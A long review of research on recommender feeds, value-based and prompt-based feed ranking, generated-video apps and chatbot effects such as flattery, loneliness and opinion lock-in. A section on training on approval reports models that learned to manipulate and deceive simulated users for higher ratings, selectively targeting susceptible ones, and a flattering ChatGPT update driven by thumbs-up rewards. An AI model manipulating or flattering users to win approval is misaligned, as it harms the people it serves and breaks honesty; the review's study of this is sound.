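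Developers can also reward variety directly. The *OneReason Technical Report* describes a Kuaishou reward that is higher when the recommendations include the right item and are also more varied. *When Diffusion Recommenders Stop Sampling* (Castres Saint Martin, Rakotomamonjy and Gallinari, 2026) reports that accuracy and variety need not conflict. It examines diffusion recommenders, which turn random noise into a recommendation step by step and so should give different results each time. Existing ones produced nearly identical lists for the same user. The researchers redesigned the training so that the model first learned to represent products and learned to rank them only at the end. Its lists varied much more, and it was 7% to 12% more accurate than the strongest competing models.

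### The limits of simulated users

Yang and colleagues did not check RecLoop's simulated shoppers against the behaviour of real ones, and they caution that its figures do not estimate how much real feeds narrow. They also ran each setting only once, so it is unclear whether the gap between OneRec's 0.057 and SASRec's 0.050 on toys would appear again in a repeat run.

The rules of the simulation also matter. RecLoop's shoppers must choose one of five recommended products in every round and cannot search for something else, buy nothing or leave. All new training data therefore comes from the system's own recommendations, which probably makes narrowing faster than in a real shop. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modelled online shopping with conventional recommenders and found that each person's purchases became broader while total demand concentrated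 on fewer products. In RecLoop, conventional recommenders narrowed what each person saw. One simulation records purchases and the other records recommendations, so the findings do not directly conflict, but the question is less settled than either study alone would suggest.

Language models can also simulate users inaccurately. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that simulated users told to be more active began to accept items that did not match their tastes in order to keep browsing. They also reported more satisfaction as they viewed more pages, whether or not the items suited them. RecLoop avoids this problem by fixing the number of choices. The problem may affect Feng and colleagues' film simulation, where the instructions to explore also made the simulated viewers more active. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites a broader evaluation that found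 systematic differences between simulated and human users.

RecLoop also covers only office products and toys, and choices among these are weak evidence of how people react to political posts or an endless run of short videos. It does not measure wellbeing, and a language model's answers to questions about mood would be poor evidence of anyone's mental health. The simulated shoppers' tastes change only because the language model rewrites their profiles to fit their recent choices. RecLoop therefore assumes that exposure can shift preferences and cannot test whether it does.

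Researchers can make simulated users more trustworthy by comparing them with real experiments. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compared them with 55 tests of food recommendations and found that simulated users matched people better when they had a realistic daily routine. The simulated users still could not see item thumbnails, which may influence real choices. Such a comparison shows whether a simulation can predict which of two recommenders people will respond to better, but not whether the simulated users' tastes would develop as real people's do over months of use.

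## User studies of feeds ranked by stated values

The generative recommenders in these simulations learn from clicks and purchases rather than instructions. Another kind of "preference-aligned" recommender reorders a feed by using a language model to match posts to what a user says they want. Researchers have tested this idea with posts from X and Bluesky, and several large platforms now accept requests in plain words. So far, the studies provide more evidence on whether such feeds do what users ask than on whether they leave users better off.

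### From a stated value to a new order

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a ranker for X around the same 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit. It works in four steps:

1. Each value gets a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more), which comes either from a questionnaire about the user's values or from sliders that the user moves.
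2. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post with its images and links, and rates how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6.
3. A formula multiplies each rating by the weight for that value and adds up the products.
4. The system sorts the posts by score and keeps X's order where scores are tied.

*score = sum over all values of (weight of the value × the post's rating for it)*

This is the engagement-ranking formula with values in place of predicted actions, and the user sets the weights instead of the company. For example, a user who wants more posts about caring and fewer about achievement could give caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5.

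| | Caring | Achievement | Score | Score if achievement has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A: a volunteer describes a day at a food bank | 4 | 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Post B: a founder celebrates record sales and thanks the staff | 1 | 6 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 6 = 7 |

Post A ranks first. If the user decides they like hearing about other people's successes and raises the weight for achievement to 1, post B moves above it.

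The rating scale gives 0 both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that contradict it. For example, a post mocking refugees and a photograph of a cat both get 0 for tolerance. Raising the weight for tolerance moves tolerant posts up, but it can't push the mocking post below the photograph.

The researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings against 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. GPT-4o differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual people differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07 points. The model's ratings are therefore about as good as another reader's. But readers typically differ by about a point, so a user may not see the values that the model identifies in a post.

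Users can also describe the feed they want in writing. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for doing this on Bluesky, developed at Princeton. A language model uses the description to suggest accounts, hashtags and other sources, and to draft instructions about what to include or limit. The user can edit all of this. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the instructions, and the tool drops posts that score 0. The user chooses how much fit, newness and popularity affect the order of the rest. Because Bonsai searches for posts, it can find material that a user's normal feed would never have shown, unlike the ranker for X, which could only reorder posts that X had already selected.

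### Can users tell the difference?

In March 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 American X users pairs of feeds made from their own For You posts. One feed contained the 20 posts, from a pool of up to about 270, that scored highest for a value the person held strongly. The other contained the first 20 in X's order. Participants correctly identified the feed with more of that value in 76.1% of comparisons. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring and 62% for freedom of action. It was no better than chance for avoiding upsetting other people, though only 17 comparisons tested that value.

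In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who moved one slider correctly identified their feed in 72.6% of comparisons, and those who moved more than one did so in 61.5%. Guessing would be right half the time, so if people either recognised their feed or guessed at random, the first group recognised it in about 45% of comparisons and the second in about 23%. People may also recognise that a feed is about caring, for example, without wanting to read it.

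The new order was almost unrelated to X's. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average rank correlation between the two orders was 0.06, so two posts kept their relative order only about 53% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation is weak evidence for this, since a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero with X's order. Epstein and colleagues' audit is better evidence because it compared users' values with the values that X's ranking promoted.

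Seven people judged 420 posts from 14 Bonsai feeds against the users' instructions. They rated 70% as relevant, 16% as irrelevant and 7% as posts that the tool should have excluded, so the tool mostly follows written instructions. But the judges had not requested the feeds themselves, so their ratings do not measure how well the instructions captured what the users had in mind. One user wanted a feed that matched their sense of humour but found that sense of humour hard to describe.

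### The work of steering a feed

Fifteen Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in summer 2025. They built 36 feeds and, for 15 of them, asked Bonsai to filter something out, such as outrage or any mention of the United States. Some were relieved that liking or replying to a post no longer affected what they saw next.

The 15 participants differed in how much work they were willing to do. Four put considerable effort into refining their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were satisfied with the first version and changed little. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. One participant wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy". Three participants accounted for about half of all Bonsai feed loads.

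The participants were volunteers interested in the subject, so most people would probably do less, as Cunningham and colleagues' findings on feed controls suggest. But plain language does reduce the effort. A participant who had built feeds with other tools said Bonsai produced in five minutes what would otherwise have taken hours.

Large platforms have begun to offer simpler versions. In December 2025, Instagram started letting users see and correct the interests its software has inferred for Reels, its short videos, according to Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me*. Two months later, its sister app Threads introduced Dear Algo, which adjusts a user's feed for three days after they publish a post that begins with those words and names a topic, as Small (2026) reports in *Threads Turns ‘Dear Algo’ Meme Into Official Feature*. Users can also repost someone else's request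 to apply it to their own feed, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). In October 2026, Facebook began letting users customise its main feed and Reels with written prompts, as MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) reports.

Google announced a similar control in August 2026 for Discover, its feed of articles. According to 1492.vision's *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs* (2026), whose publisher tracks Discover, Google turns each request into instructions to show more or less of something. YouTube keeps requests in separate feeds. According to Sharma's *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed* (2026), American users have been able since October to describe a topic, a type of video or a mood and save the resulting feed. They can save up to three feeds, or eight if they are paying subscribers.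 The feature works only in English, and a prompt expires after 30 days without use, according to Rijo's *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (2026).

No platform appears to have published how many people use these features. Rijo reports that YouTube is still tracking how custom feeds affect creators' views and revenue. The features are more limited than the research tools, since they mostly ask for topics or moods, not values. Cost may be one reason. El Malki and colleagues think that running a large language model on every post, as Bonsai does, would be too slow and expensive for a large platform. They also warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company offers controls that few people use and leaves its profitable ranking largely unchanged.

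### Do people want what they ask for?

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the news that young American social media users said they wanted with the news they engaged with. Participants had one minute to react to eight news posts as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not engage with such posts more often.

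All 20 people in the analysis, aged 19 to 24, had shown a gap between their stated values and their engagement, because the researchers excluded anyone who had not. Only four people were excluded for this reason, but this is weak evidence that nearly everyone has such a gap, because the test was easy to meet. A participant qualified by engaging with a type of low-quality news that had received no more than one coin, and ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to only 1.25 each.

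In the interviews that followed, each participant arranged posts from a pool of 15 into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a 21-year-old conservative or an undecided 18-year-old voter. These feeds put reliable sources near the top. They differed from a ranking by total engagement even more than random orders did, and most participants considered them more satisfying. The researchers used invented people partly so that participants would not worry about how their own habits looked. However, choosing for someone else also encourages people to think about what others ought to read, which may differ from what they want to read themselves.

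Four participants built feeds that resembled the engagement order. Two had deliberately thought like a social media company. The other two wanted trustworthy news but did not know which sources were reliable, so they ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. Their difficulty is a reason to let software apply a stated value, provided it can identify reliable sources better than the user can.

An aspiration can still be a good basis for a feed if the person wants help living up to it. But a user who gets only worthy material may leave for something worse, as Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck's model suggests. Some Bonsai participants wanted a feed based on both their stated wishes and their learned habits. One went back to Bluesky's ordinary Following feed after noticing that the posts they engaged with most came from accounts they already followed. Wishes also change. A participant in Kim and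 colleagues' study said people might feel liberal on some days and not on others, which is a reason to let requests expire, as Threads does.

### Narrower or wider feeds

People who control their feeds may choose to see only their own political side. Some Bonsai participants worried about this, and one said it felt bad to write rules that would create an echo chamber. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, a feed of the tweets people most wanted tilted towards their own side. The feeds in Kim and colleagues' study leaned left on average, as the participants did, but mixed sources from both sides about as much as engagement-ranked feeds did. This is only slightly reassuring, because the researchers had balanced the pool of posts, and people may find it easier to prescribe balance for an invented person than to accept it in their own feed.

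The wording of the instruction can also make a large difference. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used 9,848 overlapping stretches of viewing by 97 American YouTube users, and the recommendations that automated accounts received after replaying them. Three language models reordered up to 30 recommendations for each stretch. One instruction was only to match the ten videos the person had just watched. The other was to do that while also widening the range of topics and political views and moving conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

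The main results are for right-leaning viewing, which made up most of the data. Each figure in the table is the chance that a video of the kind described ranked above a video of any other kind, so a random order would score 0.5. The ranges cover the three models.

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Match the history | Match the history, with social goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the viewer's main recent topics | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
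| Most similar to what the viewer watched next | 0.50 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |

Matching recommendations to the viewer's history made them more relevant, but it also moved videos that shared the viewer's politics up the list and reduced the range of political views near the top. Adding the social goals removed most of this gain in relevance and restored political variety only to about the level of YouTube's own order. A simpler method that compared videos' content, without instructions, narrowed the range about as much as matching the history alone. The narrowing therefore comes from closely matching people's past viewing, whether or not a language model does it.

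The results also depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up when told only to match the history, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. In a separate test that explicitly asked for partisan content, Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. A reranker may therefore apply its developer's rules as well as the user's wishes, and the user might not know which had shaped the feed.

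Nobody in this study stated a preference. The first instruction relied on behaviour, as engagement ranking does, and the researchers chose the goals in the second. The results give reason for caution about platforms that tell a language model to "personalise" a feed, but they do not show what happens when people make specific requests. The software's labels were also rough. In a check against human judgements, 38% of the videos it labelled conspiratorial or extreme were false alarms.

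Specific requests can make a feed more varied. Several Bonsai participants said they had found people and newspapers they would not otherwise have come across. 1492.vision reports that Discover's written requests mostly bring up material that had almost never circulated there. This increases variety across the platform, but a person who asks for one niche subject could still see a narrower range than before. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level among other users, so that nobody could remove competing values altogether, though this would override some of what users ask for.

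### Time, wellbeing and lasting change

A platform has little reason to adopt these feeds if people then use it less. El Malki and colleagues cite experiments by Meta in 2020 in which partly chronological feeds reduced time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. A feed built around a person's stated interests might reduce use less. The language-model rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed use by only seconds a day, though researchers chose the goals for those rankers. None of the user studies settles whether feeds ranked by stated values reduce overall use. The Bonsai team counted how often people loaded their new feeds but did not test whether the feeds changed total time on Bluesky. A decline would not necessarily be a failure, since some people ask for a better feed because they want to scroll less.

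None of these studies measured wellbeing over time or tested for lasting changes in preferences. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recorded whether people recognised their feeds and how demanding they found the sliders in a single session. Kim and colleagues used a survey and a one-hour interview. The Bonsai study lasted longer, but it relied on interviews, usage logs and judgements of relevance. Ghasemian and colleagues analysed reordered lists without showing them to viewers.

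Some Bonsai participants filtered out politics and outrage to protect their mental health, and one was very happy to see only science news. These reactions came after a few days with the feed and don't measure depression or life satisfaction. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, hiding toxic posts made people feel worse. Those participants had not asked for the change, and people who choose their own filters may respond differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a feed people prefer will make them feel better.

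Ranking by stated values could weaken the feedback loops that theorists worry about. Bonsai does not learn from its users' clicks, so clicking on a post out of curiosity does not bring more posts on the same subject. A reranker applied to X's feed offers less protection. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that if people engage more with the posts it moves up, X's own algorithm may learn to select more posts like them. The reranker would then have fewer other posts to choose from, even if the user later changed the weights.

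## Evidence on systems that generate the content or the reply

A system that generates videos or replies can make a new item to fit one person, whereas even a feed that follows a user's stated values can show only what somebody has already posted. Companies have run large feeds of generated video, but nobody appears to have published an experiment on how these feeds affected users. Randomised experiments on chatbots have studied flattery, loneliness and one-sided searching, though most were short.

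### What changes when the system makes the item

Suppose a platform has three cycling videos and predicts that a user will watch 40% of the first, 50% of the second and 55% of the third. Even a perfect ranker can't do better than 55%, but a generator could vary the subject, the voice and the opening seconds until it produced a video that the user would watch 80% of. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the existing items limit both how moreish and how valuable a feed can be. Generation can raise both limits, and the developer's choice of reward affects which rises more.

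Generative recommenders could also speed up the effect on supply that Clementson describes. Human creators need time to learn what content ranks well, and some refuse to make it, whereas a generator can adapt in its next round of training.

Auditors usually compare a recommender's feed with a chronological version. A generated reply has no chronological version, so they need another baseline, such as what people say when asked the same question.

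### Feeds of generated video

Meta launched Vibes in September 2025 as a feed of short AI-generated videos inside its Meta AI app. According to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025), users could make a video, remix someone else's or just browse, and the feed would become more personalised over time. OpenAI released its Sora app the same month, and Sora also let people put themselves and their friends into videos.

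Users of both apps requested videos, and a recommender chose which of the results to show other people. The apps were therefore more like TikTok with synthetic clips than the made-to-order feed in the cycling example. As a next step, Mark Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta's apps would soon have an AI that could "even generate great personalized content for you".

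OpenAI said it wanted to avoid the faults of engagement ranking. In *Sora 2*, the post announcing the Sora app, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). He said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the service. He also mentioned periodic checks on users' mood and wellbeing.

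OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) states that the ranking favoured creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and that users could tell the feed what they were in the mood for. But the signals it lists were more conventional, and included views, likes, comments and remixes. The feed also used ChatGPT history unless the user turned that off. Counting remixes may reward participation, but remixes are also a form of engagement, and some people remix videos to mock them.

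OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, less than six months after launch, so it could hardly have run Altman's test first. The web and app versions closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said developers' access would end on 24 September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a lot of computing power. Interest had also fallen. New downloads dropped by 32% between November and December 2025, according to Appfigures data cited in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026).

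*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the app peaked at about a million daily users, soon fell to less than half that, and lost roughly $1 million a day. If the losses stayed that high after the fall, they came to more than $2 per user per day. Showing someone an existing video costs far less. Generated feeds don't depend on what people film, but computing costs still limit them, at least for now.

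Meta's Vibes outlasted OpenAI's Sora. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* reports that Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, and eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) covered the test in February 2026. Meta still had help pages for the Vibes app and its feeds in August 2026.

The published figures on Vibes measure use. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said retention was "looking good", and the company reported that people were generating more than ten times as much media in the Meta AI app as before the launch. Tom's Guide's *Meta AI’s mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users* cites an outside estimate that the app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in the four weeks to 17 October 2025. The timing suggests Vibes helped, but there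 was no comparison group. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of its mood and wellbeing checks.

### Training on approval

Developers train language models to give replies that people rate highly, and many chatbots have buttons, similar to the like button, for approving or disapproving of an answer. As with engagement, a user can approve of a reply that does them no good.

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to maximise positive feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. Some of the models manipulated or deceived these users to get better ratings. One told a fictional recovering addict to take a small hit of methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others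 normally.

Some invented approval rates show why training can favour this behaviour:

| How the model behaves | Approval from other users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Manipulates everyone | 30% | 95% | 31.3% |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 70% | 95% | 70.5% |

Targeted manipulation gets the highest overall approval, but the gain is only half a point. The product would look slightly better to a company tracking average approval.

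Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent manipulation by adding safety training, or by having another model remove manipulative replies from the training data. These measures sometimes helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment used models that were small even for 2024, and the simulated users reacted as the researchers had specified. Like Evans and Kasirzadeh's work on recommenders, it shows that training can produce a manipulative strategy, but it doesn't measure how often that strategy works on people.

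A milder version of the problem reached real users the following year. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it excessively flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make the flattery worse in some cases.

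OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release check specifically for flattery and went ahead. It later said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has not published data showing how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

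### What flattery does to people

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 language models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than the people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Those who used the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Training the chatbot on these ratings would have moved it towards the version that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

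Cheng and colleagues interpret participants' willingness to return as a sign of growing dependence. Their data don't show this, since people also return to advisers who help them, and a single conversation can't establish dependence. The researchers also didn't check whether participants later apologised.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made participants' political opinions more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the flattering chatbot and considered it unbiased.

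Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of two parts of flattery, one-sided facts and praise. The one-sided facts produced the change in opinions, while the praise made the conversations more enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore be warm to users and still tell them about the other side's evidence. This is more hopeful than Milli and colleagues' finding that a Twitter feed of the tweets people wanted to see also dropped tweets from the other side.

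### Loneliness and wellbeing

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran the largest early trial of ordinary chatbot use, asking 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. An early version of the paper reported that voice had some advantages over text, but that these shrank with heavy use. In the revised version, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

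People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and therefore cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to one for hours.

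Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user, in month-long trials with 3,532 people. Participants found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and grew most attached to them, but a month of regular use brought no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had talked to it about hobbies.

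Chatbots can also help people in distress when developers build them for that purpose. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression had improved by roughly 0.85σ more among those with access than among those on a waiting list. That is about 14 times the effect that leaving Facebook had on Allcott and colleagues' index of emotional state. The comparison favours Therabot because its users started with symptoms and knew they were getting treatment, and staff monitored their conversations. But Therabot's results and the null results for general chatbots suggest that a chatbot's effect depends on its design and who uses it.

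### Searching by conversation

People can create an echo chamber by asking one-sided questions. Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao (2024) tested whether chatbots encourage such questions. In their first experiment, 115 people researched a controversial topic using web search, a chatbot, or a chatbot that linked to sources. Those using a chatbot asked more questions that favoured their existing opinion than those using web search. In a second experiment, with 223 people, this bias was greater when the chatbot's answers favoured the user's opinion.

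One plausible reason is that people type a few keywords into a search engine but write full sentences to a chatbot, which leaves more room for an opinion. A search engine also returns a page of results that may conflict, whereas a chatbot usually gives a single answer. Sharma, Liao and Xiao studied short sessions with early systems, so the size of the difference may have changed.

In 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants, Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky (2025) found that people often word their searches narrowly, in ways that reflect what they already believe, for example by looking up the dangers of caffeine rather than its effects. The narrow results left those beliefs largely intact, whether they came from a search engine or a chatbot. When the researchers made the system return broader answers to the same narrow questions, people revised their beliefs more and found the answers about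 as useful. Companies could therefore broaden what users learn even if users keep asking narrow questions.

A chatbot can also argue against its user. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their theory with GPT-4, which was instructed to persuade them out of it. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, a longer follow-up than in most feed experiments. Chatbots could also be used to spread false beliefs this way, and few users would ask for one that disputed a theory they believed.

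### The lock-in hypothesis

These experiments examine how a chatbot affects its users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) also consider the reverse effect, in which users' opinions become training data for the chatbot's next version. They propose that people and language models can keep confirming one another's beliefs until a whole population settles on a false one that new evidence can hardly change.

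Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, all estimating an unknown number. In every round, each user makes a noisy private measurement and combines it with the adviser's latest estimate. The adviser then combines all the users' estimates and reports back. λ₁ is how much weight the adviser gives to each user's stated belief, and λ₂ is how much each user gives to the adviser's. The outcome depends on one product:

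*(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂*

The group's estimate settles on the truth if the product is below 1, but never does if it is above 1. With 100 users, the product is exactly 1 when the weights are 0.1 each way.

The cause is double counting. A user's early error reaches the adviser, which passes it back, and the user mistakes it for independent evidence. The product is the factor by which the error's weight changes in each round trip. At 1.1, the weight grows about 117-fold in 50 trips, while new measurements arrive only at a steady rate. At 0.9, it shrinks to about half a percent of its original value over the same 50 trips. The group also grows more confident because everyone seems to agree.

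The result shows only that the group misses the exact truth, possibly by very little. The early errors of 100 independent users would partly cancel out, so the group might end up nearly right but far too confident. The model also assumes that people never discover where the adviser's opinions come from and never change how much they trust it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that AI gains independently of human opinion, could counteract the group's error.

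They then simulated the process in words. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions on a topic from the internet forum Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and reported a summary back to them. On each of four topics, opinions gathered near one end of a 0-to-1 scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. However, the simulated people received no new evidence about the topic, and because one model played every part, the agreement may partly reflect that model's own biases.

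The real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations in which 167,062 users talked to versions of ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad themes near the trunk. Their main measure of diversity depends on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If the tree has a million concepts and such a branch typically has a thousand, diversity is 0.5. Diversity is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

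The main analysis covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. Stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. The trend in diversity turned downwards after all three switches that the team could test. Most things that affect conversations change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend at those dates suggests that the new versions caused it.

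When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six of their measures indicated lower diversity after updates. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). They describe the evidence as early and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

Even a definite drop would not show that people had come to agree, because people on opposite sides of a debate, such as the one over abortion rights, may use the same concepts. The updates might also have changed what people used the models for. It is unclear how much each new version had learned from users' conversations, which the feedback loop depends on. A company could test the hypothesis better by training two versions, one with recent user data and one without, and assigning users to them at random.

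### How far the comparison with feeds goes

The most direct parallel with engagement ranking is the use of short-term approval as a measure of value. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. A thumbs-up would have recorded that preference but not the effect on the relationship. This also weakens the idea that explicit feedback is enough to fix engagement ranking, even though a rating is more deliberate than a click.

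Feedback loops carry over less completely from feeds to chatbots. A chatbot that remembers its user can adapt to them as a feed does, and conversations can also influence later training. But a feed constantly updates its predictions from what each person watches, whereas the loop in the lock-in hypothesis usually needs a new version of the model. Training a chatbot on long-term retention could also create an incentive to change users' preferences, as in a recommender that plans ahead, but no experiment has yet shown a deployed chatbot steering people's tastes to make them easier to please.

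Personalised feeds can send users into separate niches, but most users of a particular chatbot share one underlying model, which is more likely to cause homogenisation. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalising chatbots would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. A fault in a shared model reaches everyone at once, though the company can remove it just as quickly. OpenAI started withdrawing its flattering update within days, whereas people who turned off X's ranking still followed the accounts it had led them to.

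Chatbot users also say what they want, which a feed mostly has to infer. Someone can ask for the best argument against their own view and get it in seconds. This is an advantage over an engagement-ranked feed, but Leung and Urminsky's results show that it is limited, because the wording of a request can already contain the bias.

Subscriptions weaken the incentive to maximise use without removing it. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each hour of use costs the company 20 cents. The company keeps $14 a month from someone who uses the service for 30 hours and $8 from someone who uses it for 60. But if the lighter user has a 10% chance of cancelling each month and the heavier user a 4% chance, they will stay for 10 and 25 months on average. The company then earns $140 in total from the lighter user and $200 from the heavier one. It would have a reason to encourage heavy use if that use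 caused people to stay.

Advertising gives chatbot companies the usual incentive to increase engagement. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of the free and cheapest paid versions. Meta, which has its own chatbot, already earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. On the January investor call, its finance chief, Susan Li, said that personalised replies had increased engagement in early tests and that the company expected to personalise its chatbot much further in 2026.
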